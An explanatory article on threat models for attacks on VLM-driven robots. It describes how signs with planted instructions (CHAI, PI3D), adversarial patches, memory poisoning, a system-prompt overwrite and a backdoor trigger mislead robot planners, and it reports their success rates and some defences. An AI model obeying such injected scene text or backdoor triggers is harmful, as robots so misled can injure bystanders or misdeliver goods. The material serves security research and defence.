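# Threat models for attacks on vision-language decision modules in robots

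## What is a vision-language decision module, and what does a threat model of it state?

A vision-language decision module is the part of a robot's software that uses a vision-language model (VLM) to choose an action or produce a plan from camera images and a prompt. A VLM takes images and text as input and generates text. A threat model describes what an attacker can access, what they know, what they want, and what the analysis leaves out. Security researchers write one before they test an attack or a defence, because a robot that is safe from one attacker can be vulnerable to another.

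Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three generations of robots in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large pretrained models. The first generation, industrial robots, repeated pre-programmed movements. The second mapped their surroundings and computed collision-free paths, often very reliably, but had no representation of what the mapped objects were, so a path planner treated a traffic cone and a cardboard box alike as occupied space. The third adds a pretrained model that can tell such objects apart and follow open-ended instructions. The model can also read signs, so anyone who puts up a sign can give it text input.

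### One decision, from camera frame to motion

Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reported that the Coco 2 robot drives without a remote human driver, at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes. Its Nvidia Jetson computer lets large models run close to the robot, according to Jones. The article doesn't describe the software that picks the robot's actions, so the example here is an invented delivery robot that uses a VLM to pick them. This robot is travelling along a pavement and comes to some roadworks.

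The camera takes a frame, and the software sends it to the VLM together with two pieces of text. One is the developer's system prompt: standing instructions, hidden from outsiders, about the robot's job and its rules. The other is the task prompt, which in this design is the same at every step and asks which of a few actions the robot should take next. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey of robots that move among people, condenses the step into a formula, here with slightly simpler notation:

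$$B_t = \Phi_\theta(I_t, \rho_t)$$

$I_t$ is the image at time $t$, $\rho_t$ is the text, $\theta$ is the model's learned parameters, and $B_t$ is the output the model passes to the rest of the robot, which can be an explanation, a score for each candidate path, a waypoint or a named action.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes how the module processes an image. A vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of embeddings (lists of numbers), which the language model takes in as context alongside the tokens, or word pieces, of the prompt. This step matters for security because the developer's rules and the image of the street reach the model in one sequence. Markers show where the developer's part begins and ends, but only training makes the model give that part priority; no rule in the software enforces it. A sign in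 the image is therefore a second way, besides the prompt, for language to enter the model.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and an ordinary program extracts the choice from the text. Developers make this parsing easier by restricting the answer's form. In *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), a navigation system that calls Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at every decision step, the model answers in a structured format that the parser can read even when the answer contains errors. In *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* (2026), the VLM chooses from a short list of turns and waypoints, which the software updates at each step, or outputs STOP to mark a subtask as complete.

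Last comes the controller. In *Uni-LaViRA* a second, smaller model draws a box around the target in the image, and from there on the work is geometry. The controller picks a pixel $(u, v)$ inside the box, reads the depth $d$ at that pixel, and computes the point in space

$$p = d\,K^{-1}[u, v, 1]^{\top}$$

where $K$ is a matrix that holds the camera's focal length and image centre. A classical planner then finds a route to $p$ across a grid of free and occupied cells. For the delivery robot at the roadworks, "pass on the left" becomes a point a few metres ahead, then a path, then wheel speeds. Then the next frame arrives.

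This division of labour limits the effects of a bad answer. A controller that checks for collisions will not drive the robot into a wall because the VLM chose badly, but it may well drive it smoothly to the wrong place. *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot systems (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point about safety filters in general: a robot can obey every limit on force and speed and still carry a cup to a destination the attacker chose.

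### Written choices and direct actions

Much of the research on attacks concerns a related system, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into motor actions, without a separate written plan. Gao and colleagues distinguish VLAs, which generate robot actions, from VLMs, which process images and language. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives a cooking example in which the actions are a number of steps up, left and down, followed by closing the gripper. In Gong and colleagues' scheme, a VLM usually serves as the planning module, while a VLA covers both planning and the policy module, which turns a plan into something the robot can execute.

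The names do not reliably follow this distinction. *APPLV* (2026) presents its model as a VLA, but the model outputs settings for a classical navigation planner, which issues the velocity commands. For a security analysis, it is safer to ignore the label and identify what the model outputs and which component could still block it.

Whether a finding carries over from one kind to the other depends on which part of the model the attack targets. Many VLAs consist of a VLM backbone with an action generator on top, so a weakness in how the backbone processes images plausibly affects both kinds. Gao and colleagues report on EDPA, an adversarial patch (an image pattern computed to mislead a model) that disrupts how the backbone matches images to text, regardless of the type of action generator. The tests used VLAs in simulated manipulation tasks, and the attack needed access to the encoder's internal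 representations. The results give reason to expect that VLM planners with a similar encoder are also vulnerable, but they don't establish failure rates for a delivery robot.

Findings about the output carry over much less well. RoboGuard, a defence for robots that plan in language, checks each written plan against safety rules before the robot executes it. Gao and colleagues cite tests in which it cut the success rate of harmful instructions from 92.3% to 2.3% when the attacker had not adapted to it. A VLA that acts directly writes no plan for RoboGuard to check, so RoboGuard would not protect it from a patch attack.

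An attacker can slow a decision module by provoking a long answer only if the length of its answer can vary. OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, encodes each action as six numbers for the arm's movement and one for the gripper, so its answer has the same length whatever the camera sees. Some VLAs, such as the OpenVLA variant ECoT, write out reasoning before they act. ECoT needs more computation when it reasons more, so an attacker could slow it by provoking longer reasoning.

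### What an answer costs in time

A language model generates each token from the image, the prompt and all the tokens it has already produced. It cannot start on the fiftieth token before it has the forty-ninth. With fixed settings, Han and colleagues note, the time for a whole answer therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens generated. As a rule of thumb:

$$T(n) \approx T_0 + n\tau$$

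Here $T_0$ is the time the model needs to take in the image and the prompt, $n$ is the number of generated tokens and $\tau$ is the time per token. As a plausible made-up example, suppose $T_0$ is 0.3 seconds and $\tau$ is 0.02 seconds. An answer of 40 tokens then takes 1.1 seconds, and one of 800 tokens takes 16.3 seconds. The answer is twenty times as long, but the slowdown ratio, which is the response time under attack divided by the time on the matching clean input, is about 15 because $T_0$ has not changed. These times are approximate, since each further token takes slightly longer to generate as the context grows. The robot also spends time on sensing, queues, any network link and moving its motors.

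A camera frame of a given size usually yields about the same number of tokens whatever it shows. A new sign in the street therefore adds almost nothing to $T_0$, and if it delays this robot's model, it does so by increasing $n$.

Generation ends only when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the text as complete, or when the software stops it at a length limit, the token budget. The model predicts the end-of-sequence token like any other, so that token depends on everything in the context, including the picture. The budget doesn't depend on the context, so if the developer sets it at $N$ tokens, generation takes at most about $T_0 + N\tau$, whatever text is on the sign.

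A tight output limit can also cut the model off before it names an action, because many prompts ask for some reasoning first and the choice at the end. The parser then has nothing to pass on, and whether the robot stops, repeats its last action or calls a human depends on how developers wrote the software around the model.

### The parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against manipulated inputs, describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a robot, it helps to also state what the owner wants to protect (the asset) and to list explicitly what the threat model excludes, because a robot in a public street can be attacked in many other ways.

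The usual goals come from computer security. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, names three and defines them for predictive systems such as classifiers, but they fit a decision module without much strain:

- Integrity: the attacker makes the system perform against its purpose. The delivery robot crosses when it should wait, or goes to the wrong door.
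- Availability: the attacker disrupts timely and reliable access to the system. A correct answer that comes too late counts as a breach.
- Confidentiality, for which NIST prefers the word privacy: the attacker obtains restricted information, such as the model's parameters or training data. For the robot one would add the system prompt and the footage of people's front doors.

Physical safety is missing from that list, and Gong and colleagues deliberately leave it off theirs too, because they treat it as a consequence of security and privacy failures rather than a separate category. That keeps a taxonomy tidy, but for a robot's owner it seems better to list safety as a separate goal, since the same ten-second delay that lets a meal go cold on an empty pavement could cause a collision in a bike lane. The threat model should also state the attacker's motive. Carlini and colleagues remark in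 a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, though the literature often uses that example. Attackers could have a financial reason to target a delivery robot, since it carries goods worth stealing.

Access means what the attacker can change or observe. Knowledge means what the attacker has learned about the inside of the system, and three terms cover it:

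- White-box: the attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and parameters.
- Grey-box: the attacker knows or sees part of the inside.
- Black-box: the attacker knows nothing of the inside, but may have query access, the ability to give the system inputs and watch its outward behaviour.

Two papers can both report a grey-box attack but assume quite different attackers. NIST uses the term for an attacker who knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its parameters. Gong and colleagues use it for one who can see internal signals while the model runs, such as the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

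Han and colleagues spell out a threat model for almost exactly the delivery robot's situation, an attacker who puts readable text where a robot's camera will see it. Adapted to the robot, it looks like this:

| Part | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Asset | A correct and timely choice of the next action; the people nearby; the parcel |
| Goal | Availability: make the robot take longer to decide |
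| Access | Place a sign, poster or screen in the camera's view; watch what the robot does and how long it takes |
| Knowledge | Black-box: no parameters or internal signals, and neither of the two prompts |
| Limits | A human can read the text; it fills one small region of the image; distance, angle and blur affect it; the attacker cannot change the token budget |
| Exclusions | Malware, altered weights, poisoned training data, tampering with or blinding the sensors, attacks on the network |

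In the formula above, this attacker may alter only part of $I_t$. Older work on manipulated images set a different limit. As Carlini and colleagues explain, an altered input $x'$ typically counts only if it stays close to the original $x$, so that $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$ for some measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$ and a small $\epsilon$. They concede that this limit matches real threats poorly but defend it as a well-defined place to start. A poster exceeds the limit because it completely changes its patch of the image, and passers-by can see it.

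An attack that a threat model excludes may still be likely. Han and colleagues leave out the network because earlier work has studied it at length, but a robot that sends its images to a distant server is still exposed to attacks on the network.

### Why a result needs its assumptions

Gao and colleagues state that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and the attacks in their survey show why. Among attacks on VLAs, BackdoorVLA reached an average success rate of 58.4%, and a small visual patch cut the robot's task success by up to 100% in simulation. The patch's higher figure does not show that it is the greater threat, because the two attacks assume different access and define success differently. BackdoorVLA's attacker must have access to the model during training, and the attack succeeds only if the robot carries out a long sequence of actions the attacker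 has chosen. The patch attacker needs access only to the scene and the camera's view, and any task failure counts as success. A third attack, RoboPAIR, often reached 100% on robots controlled by language models, but its attacker writes the robot's instructions. The invented delivery robot takes no instructions from passers-by, so RoboPAIR's success rate is of little use for estimating the risk from strangers in the street.

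Claims about defences also need a threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, anyone could refute "Our robot resists attack" by cutting the robot's wires. "No printed sign of this size makes our robot take more than two seconds to decide" is specific enough that a single sign could disprove it. Slowing the robot by editing its system prompt would be a useful finding, but it would not disprove this claim, which covers only printed signs.

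Researchers have reason to assume different levels of attacker knowledge for attacks and defences. An attack is more impressive when the attacker knows less, so Han and colleagues give their attacker neither the parameters nor the prompts. For defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that assumes the attacker knows the whole design. Attackers who know more can still use a black-box attack, but they may defeat a defence that has held only against black-box attackers.

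A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A developer who relies on a secret system prompt can replace it in minutes. It is harder to be sure that nobody can extract the prompt, because it shapes every action the robot takes in public.

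## Which parts of the robot can an attacker reach?

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can first influence a system. Gao and colleagues name five such points for a robot: its observations, instructions, learned components, communication interfaces and control commands. Each covers very different kinds of access. For example, an attacker can change what the robot observes by taping a pattern to a lamp post, which takes a minute in the street, or by wiring in a device behind the camera, which requires tools and an unattended robot. Dividing the five by the access they require gives eight entry points.

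How many of the eight a robot has depends on what it can do. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, notes that a face-recognition door lock exposes only its sensors, while a robot that plans, remembers and calls outside tools exposes those functions too. The invented delivery robot has no long-term memory and no outside tools, so attacks on those functions matter only if its developer adds them.

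### Eight entry points and the access they take

Anyone who can walk past the robot can change its surroundings. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), a study of robots controlled by a language model, describes an attacker who can place, alter or replace text labels on objects but cannot reach the robot's code, its prompt templates or the model's interface. Some robots also take images from a camera fixed to a building, so a sign in that camera's view can influence the robot even if the robot never passes it.

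An attacker needs only a line of sight to blind the robot's camera, but has to open the robot to alter images on their way to the computer. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that the standard link between an image sensor and a computer carries pixels without encryption or authentication. Hardware inserted into that link can feed in fabricated video, which the computer accepts as coming from its own camera, and anyone can buy a suitable adapter. Li and colleagues cite a related attack, HitM, that alters the images before the operating system processes them. An attacker who has opened the housing could take the parcel, so tampering with the link makes sense mainly for someone who wants the robot to keep working and go where they choose.

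To give spoken instructions, an attacker must be within earshot of a robot that treats overheard speech as input. Dorzhiev tested this route with synthetic recordings, which a speech-recognition program transcribed once before the runs began. The malicious meaning survived transcription, but the test did not include street noise or distance. Typed instructions usually require an operator's account, so a stranger needs a stolen password or a hijacked session. The delivery robot takes no instructions from passers-by, so of these two routes, an attacker can use only the operator's account.

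An attacker normally needs access to the developer's software to change the system prompt, but a careless configuration can give that access to anyone nearby. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) describes such a fault in the conversation app of the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot. When the operator started the app with its web interface on, any device that could reach the interface over the network could replace the system prompt without logging in. The new prompt took effect at once and could persist across sessions, and the app did not notify the operator.

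Memory is a slower way into the same prompt, because the software retrieves stored entries and adds them to what the model reads. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports attacks that need progressively less access:

- AgentPoison's attacker can write to the collection of documents the agent consults. It succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the collection poisoned.
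- MINJA's attacker only sends ordinary queries, which the agent then stores.
- eTAMP's attacker never contacts the agent and only alters a web page that the agent will visit.

These were software agents, as were the two in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), where memory poisoning succeeded in about half of attempts on average. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes how a poisoned memory entry could give a robot a false object location or a false safety rule. If a delivery robot stored what it read on signs, a stranger with a poster might be able to write to its memory, although the results from software agents don't show how often that would work.

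An attacker who controls an external tool, such as a map or weather service, can return false data. The attacker can also influence the model before it calls the tool, because the tool server sends a plain-language description of each tool, and the model reads that description as trusted context (*Securing the AI Agent*, 2026).

To attack a network link, the attacker has to get between the robot and the computer that runs the model, for example with a rogue wireless access point. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change the sensor data and requests the robot sends from attacks that change the commands it receives. Gong and colleagues cite a study of a vacuum robot with a cloud model in which an attacker could either hide obstacles from the model or replace its safe answer with an unsafe motor command.

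Attacks on model weights and training data happen before the robot is deployed, when the attacker alters a model or dataset that the developer will later use. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes how a Binghamton University team planted a backdoor in the language model that planned a mobile robot's tasks. When a request contained the trigger, the robot fetched an apple as asked and then brought a plastic knife down on a model hand. The attack required a second kind of access, because someone also had to get the trigger into a request. The team sees the main danger in robots that rely on third-party models.

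The command channel carries orders to the motors, often through ROS, a widely used robot software framework. *From bits to atoms* (2026) cites internet-wide scans that found exposed ROS systems through which outsiders might read sensors and even move the robot. ROS 2, the successor to ROS, can authenticate messages, but Dorzhiev notes that this is off by default. In his simulated robot, an attacker with access to ROS 2 published false readings for the LiDAR, a laser range sensor, and the language model took the targeted action in all 30 runs of each variant. Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same attacker could have sent velocity commands directly, without using the model. The false readings help conceal the attack, because the robot appears in the logs to be reacting sensibly to obstacles.

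Commercial robots with serious protection can still be vulnerable. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), which assessed the Unitree G1, found both a two-layer encryption system and critical vulnerabilities.

### One robot as a data-flow diagram

Attackers can combine entry points, and a list of them doesn't show how an attack travels from one part of the robot to another. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces those paths for one design, a ground robot that sends sensor data over a wireless link to an edge server, a computer near the robot. The server builds a prompt, sends it to a language model in the cloud, and turns the answer into commands.

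They draw this as a data-flow diagram, which shows programs, data stores, outside parties and the data that passes between them. The edge server holds five programs:

- a user interface for the operator
- a vision encoder, which turns images and other sensor data into a description of the scene
- a prompt builder
- a manager for traffic with the model
- an orchestrator, which turns plans into commands

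It also holds three data stores, for session memory, for skills and tools, and for prompts and policies.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of the system into a more trusted one. The diagram has two, one around the edge server and one around the robot. The cloud model lies outside both, because the robot's operator controls neither its weights nor its training. Data enters or leaves the protected areas at six crossings:

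- (i) The operator sends tasks to the edge server and receives status reports.
- (ii) The edge server sends prompts to the cloud model and receives plans.
- (iii) An external camera sends video to the edge server.
- (iv) An external service supplies data, either to the edge server or to the cloud model while it works on an answer.
- (v) The edge server sends commands to the robot over the wireless link and receives sensor data.
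- (vi) The robot observes its surroundings and acts on them.

Nagaraja and colleagues then define six classes of adversary. They count the cloud model as one, and treat every answer it gives as possibly unsafe. Another is close enough to the network to read or change traffic. The other four are a malicious or compromised external service, a compromised source of images (including someone who puts a patch in the scene), a malicious or unwitting user, and a person with physical access for long enough to insert hardware. None of the six can run privileged code at the start, but they may work together.

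At each crossing the researchers apply STRIDE, a checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They find that conventional hacking, attacks on machine learning and malicious prompts can all occur at the same crossings. For example, an attacker at the wireless link can rewrite commands or disturb images on their way to the vision encoder, and the text of a sign passes through the same link inside an ordinary frame. Repudiation is a problem at every crossing because no component keeps tamper-evident logs. After a collision, the owner could not establish whether an operator, the model, a sign or a network intruder had caused it.

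The analysis ends in three attack chains:

- **A malicious instruction.** An operator, or someone using an operator's account, submits a harmful task at (i). It reaches the cloud model at (ii), returns as an unsafe plan, and goes to the robot at (v), which carries it out at (vi).
- **A sign in front of the external camera.** The image enters at (iii), the vision encoder turns it into a scene description, and the model at (ii) treats the attacker's text as an instruction. The plan then takes the same route to the motors.
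- **A poisoned tool reply.** The cloud model consults an external service at (iv), and the reply contains instructions. The edge server has no record of the exchange and receives only the resulting plan.

Nagaraja and colleagues count five crossings for the sign, but they list (vi) twice, first to mean the place where the sign stands. They define (vi) as lying between the robot and its surroundings, so a sign visible only to the external camera involves four crossings: (iii), (ii), (v) and (vi). Any of the three chains could also leave text in session memory, and the attack would then recur whenever the prompt builder retrieved that text.

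The researchers analyze these attack chains and name a test on a physical robot as a next step. They support each chain with published attacks, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. For the malicious instruction, they cite RoboPAIR and BadRobot, which made real robots take harmful actions. For the sign, they cite images that hijacked the output of multimodal models, and for the tool reply, they cite attacks on software applications. In those last two chains, they infer that the model's bad answer would make the robot move.

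They also conclude that nothing between the user interface and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. This is true of the robot in their diagram, but a developer could add a plan checker such as RoboGuard.

Nagaraja and colleagues leave out poisoned training data and attacks on the model's supply chain because the model belongs to a third party, so their diagram does not include the Binghamton backdoor. They also leave out groups of robots, physical destruction, and attackers who already have privileged access or the capabilities of a nation state. They concentrate on vision and mention spoken commands only as a possible extension. The crossings depend on the design, since a model on board the robot would remove the network path at (ii).

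### Classifying an attack by the first boundary it compromises

A backdoor with a spoken trigger could count as an attack on training, on instructions or on planning. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, settle such cases with one rule: an attack belongs to the first trust boundary that the attacker directly compromises. They write an attack as

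$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

where $B_0$ is that first boundary, $M$ is the method, $P$ is the path through later components and $E$ is the final effect. The Binghamton attack therefore belongs to the supply chain, because the team altered the model before anyone spoke to the robot. The trigger in the request and the movement of the knife come later on the path.

Liu and colleagues find $B_0$ by asking twelve questions in a fixed order and stopping at the first yes. The first question is whether someone planted the malicious influence during training or in a distributed component, and the last is whether the attacker acts directly on motors, stopping mechanisms or the robot's availability. Each question corresponds to one of twelve attack surfaces, which they group into five layers. The table shows how often each surface appears in the 58 attack records and 61 defence records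 they had collected by 15 August 2026.

| Layer | Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Model, training data, third-party components | 16 | 12 |
| External input | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| | Context, memory, retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
| | Physical semantic environment: signs, labels, screens | 10 | 5 |
| | Sensors: pixels, patches, sound, LiDAR | 29 | 20 |
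| | World state and localisation | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| | Task plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| | Action, code and tool interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, network, external services | 6 | 2 |
| | Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution | Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |

The columns add up to far more than 58 and 61 because one record can carry several codes. The codes cover surfaces an attack reached later as well as the one where it began, so the counts don't show how many attacks started at each surface. All 29 attack records coded for action interfaces have at least one other code. BadRobot, for example, is also coded for user instructions, internal reasoning and task plans. So the table doesn't mean that half of the attacks started at the action interface.

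Most defences sit close to the motors, with 46 of the 61 defence records covering action interfaces. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an engineering preference, since a final check before the robot moves can help whichever component failed earlier. But such a check may miss poisoned memory or a forged map, and it stops the robot needlessly if it is too cautious. Networks and middleware have the fewest defences relative to attacks, with 2 defence records and 6 attack records.

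Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure research attention, not how likely an attack is. Patches may appear in so many papers partly because researchers can test them easily on standard benchmarks. Few papers cover attacks on memory, cloud services or fleets of robots, but these could matter a great deal in commercial use.

Some attacks are hard to classify. The replaced system prompt on the Reachy Mini fits the context surface, which covers language the model reads apart from the user's current task. But the attacker got in through an unprotected network service, which suggests the infrastructure layer. Liu and colleagues concede that their coding involves judgement.

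### A misleading sign under both schemes

Suppose the delivery robot uses the edge-and-cloud design and reaches the roadworks, where someone has put up a false diversion sign. The camera takes a sharp picture, the model reads the sign correctly, and the robot turns into the wrong street.

In Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram, the sign enters at (vi) because the robot's own camera sees it. The frame travels over the wireless link at (v) to the edge server, where the vision encoder turns it into a scene description. A prompt containing that description goes to the cloud model at (ii), and the plan comes back the same way. The orchestrator then sends the command over (v), and the robot makes the turn at (vi). The attack therefore crosses (ii), (v) and (vi) in both directions.

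Liu and colleagues would classify the first boundary as the physical semantic environment, because the camera worked properly and the fault was that the system gave too much influence to the words it read. They describe this kind of attack as a path from environmental text through perception, plan and action to physical effect.

In both accounts, the attack starts in the scene, and the robot takes a wrong turn because the system treats something it saw as an instruction. Neither account gives a simple remedy. Liu and colleagues propose that text in the surroundings may inform the robot but must not override the user's goal. That rule does not stop a false diversion sign, which misstates the route without changing the goal, and a robot that ignored every diversion sign would drive into real trenches.

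Changing a detail of the attack can change its classification in one account but not the other. If the attacker puts up an adversarial patch instead of a readable sign, the crossing in the diagram is still (vi), but Liu and colleagues move the attack to the sensor surface because the image itself now misleads the model. They call this distinction critical, since a patch calls for a vision encoder that is harder to fool and a sign calls for limits on what scene text may change. However, eight of the ten attack records they code for signs and labels also carry the sensor code, so their counts do not clearly separate the two. If only an external camera sees the readable sign, Liu and colleagues' label stays the same, but the entry point in the diagram moves from (vi) to (iii). The diagram is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know which data flow to check.

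Neither label shows how much access the attacker needed. Nagaraja and colleagues discuss tampering with the camera cable under crossing (vi), along with signs that anyone can put up. By Liu and colleagues' rules, cable tampering would fall under sensors, along with patches that anyone can stick to a wall.

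## What can an attacker do who controls only what the camera sees?

A camera-only attacker can change what is in front of the robot's camera but cannot edit the prompts, log in to the software, touch the network or open the housing. For the delivery robot, this could be anyone on the pavement with a printer. Experiments show that such an attacker can sometimes choose a robot's next action with a readable sign, or make a robot fail at its task with a printed pattern. Success rates vary widely, and many come from images that researchers altered on a computer, not from objects placed in front of a real camera.

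### Two ways to mislead the model

When an attacker uses scene text, which is readable writing in the robot's surroundings, the model reads the words correctly but trusts them more than it should. In one test in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a small robot vehicle faced a second vehicle that blocked its way and carried a sign with an instruction to proceed. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that chose the robot's actions, reported the sign's wording accurately and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

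An adversarial patch distorts the embeddings that the vision encoder produces, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The patch doesn't need to contain any words. Burbano and colleagues tested one on LLaVA-1.6, an open model, which had to pick the safer of two rooftops. In one example, stray internal markers broke up the model's description of the scene, and it picked the wrong roof.

Text in the scene can also make a model's description wrong, so a wrong description does not prove that a patch caused it. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) show a whiteboard that made a model describe a suburban street as a library. They sort answers into four kinds: (1) the model repeats the statement the sign instructs it to make, (2) its account of the scene shifts towards the sign's claim, (3) it reports the sign's content without accepting it as true, or (4) it doesn't mention the sign's content.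 They count only the first two as successful attacks. In the third kind, the model reads the sign as well as in the first, but treats the words as part of the scene.

The look of a sign also matters, which makes the two mechanisms harder to tell apart. Burbano and colleagues show a sign that failed to make a driving system move off while pedestrians were crossing, though the same word in different colours succeeded. A person could read both versions, so the word's meaning can't explain the difference. The colours may have made the text easier for the model to read or affected the model's representation of the image in some other way.

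### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") uses a language model to propose short texts for a sign, tries them on the target model, and searches for the wording and colours that work best across a set of images. During the attack, the attacker controls only the scene, but they prepare the sign by querying the target model and know its system prompt. This attacker knows more than the one in the delivery robot's threat model.

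Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign stood on the crowded one. In the second, DriveLM, a driving system, answered questions about street scenes and then chose an action such as braking. In the third, CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a police car, and the attacker labelled a civilian car as one. They attacked GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. The table gives the results on images that the search had not used. The figures without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway.

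| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, a model that reads street signs more reliably would also be more vulnerable to an attacker's signs. In the driving task, InternVL often chose the attacker's action even without a sign, so its attack success rate overstates the sign's effect, which was only 18 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a top success rate of 95.5% for the police-car task, but the highest rate for that task in its results tables is 92.5%.

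A sign optimised for several views of a scene is more useful to an attacker than one optimised for a single image. In the landing task, signs optimised for one image each succeeded 84% of the time on those images but only 48% of the time on new ones. A sign optimised for many images succeeded 73% of the time on those images and 71% of the time on new ones. An attacker on the street rarely knows exactly which frame the robot will use, so the success rate on new images is the relevant one.

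The researchers also measured how much the wording and the colours each contributed. In the landing task with GPT-4o, optimised colours with poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 26%, and the two together 73%. For the police car, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 87% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised this only to 92%.

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and placed them either on the vehicle blocking the robot's way or beside it. They photographed the scene with the robot's own camera from different positions and in different lighting, then asked each model whether to stop or proceed. GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the vehicle and 93% with the sign beside it. InternVL's figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. For the no-attack comparison, the researchers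 removed the objects that carried the signs, so the test had no harmless sign as a control. An added object alone could hardly explain GPT-4o's jump from 4% to around 90%, but it might account for part of InternVL's smaller rise.

These rates count the model's decisions on photographs, not collisions. The researchers tested a full loop, in which each decision moves the robot and changes what it sees next, but only in a flight simulator. The simulated drone landed on the safe roof in every run without a sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with one.

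### The position of the sign

A sign also has to be where the camera will see it and where it looks like it belongs. PI3D, the attack in Li and Chen's study, keeps the text simple and searches for the position and orientation of the object that carries it. The attack uses one model to help choose the placement and targets a different one, so the placement is not tuned to the victim model.

The test scenes were an office, a home and a suburban street built in a game engine, and a virtual camera moved through each along two routes. One route followed straight lines, with 50 stops and eight views at each stop. The other was the recorded path of a person wandering freely. Averaged over the three scenes, the signs succeeded in 58% to 67% of frames, depending on the route and the pair of models.

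The search made the most difference with the newest victim, Gemini-2.5-Flash. With a single placement and no search, signs misled it in about 30% of frames, compared with 46% to 54% for the two older victims. After the search, the rate rose to about 60%, close to the others. The model that chose the placements also changed in this comparison, so the results can't be attributed to the victim's resistance alone. Still, a defender who tries a few signs in arbitrary places may conclude that a robot is much safer than it is.

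For the real-world test, a model described where to put an object such as a whiteboard, and a person wrote the text on it, placed it and took a new photograph. The attack succeeded on 56% of images with GPT-4o-mini and 52% with Gemini-2.0-Flash. Some of the 216 images were photographs that Li and Chen had digitally blurred, cropped, rotated or recoloured. If they applied all five alterations to every photograph, only 36 images were unaltered.

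The victim model described the scene, but no robot acted on its descriptions, so these rates measure how often a sign corrupts the information a planner would receive. If a delivery robot uses its VLM to choose among a few actions, a false description might not change the choice, or it might send the robot down the wrong street.

Li and Chen also added one line to the prompt telling the victim model to ignore any instructions inside the image. This reduced the share of frames in which the signs worked from 63% to 49% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and from 65% to 43% for GPT-4o-mini. Another defence asked the model to output a code word whenever an image contained instructions. The model missed all of the attacker's signs and raised a false alarm on 14% of clean images. The researchers think the signs overrode the check itself, which would be the same failure of authority, since the model that had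 to detect the instructions was also the one that obeyed them.

### A patch against robot arms

The patch mentioned earlier, which cut simulated task success by up to 100%, comes from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024). They mainly attacked OpenVLA, using colourful patches that covered about 5% of the image. They computed each patch to push movements as far as possible from the correct ones, to send the arm in a wrong direction, or to force chosen parts of the movement to a fixed value, such as no movement.

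Computing the patches required white-box access, because the method works backwards through the model's parameters to find which pixel changes increase the error. Once a patch has been printed, someone with access only to the scene and no knowledge of the model could place it. A threat model that describes the patch as a camera-only attack should therefore specify who computed it.

| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
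|---|---|---|
| Trials | 500 in each of four task groups | 100 |
| How the patch reached the model | Pasted into the image at chosen spots | In view of a webcam in a fixed position |
| Failure without a patch | 23.5% | Excluded in advance |
| Failure with a random-noise patch | 28.3% | Not reported |
| Failure with a computed patch | Up to 100% | 43% |

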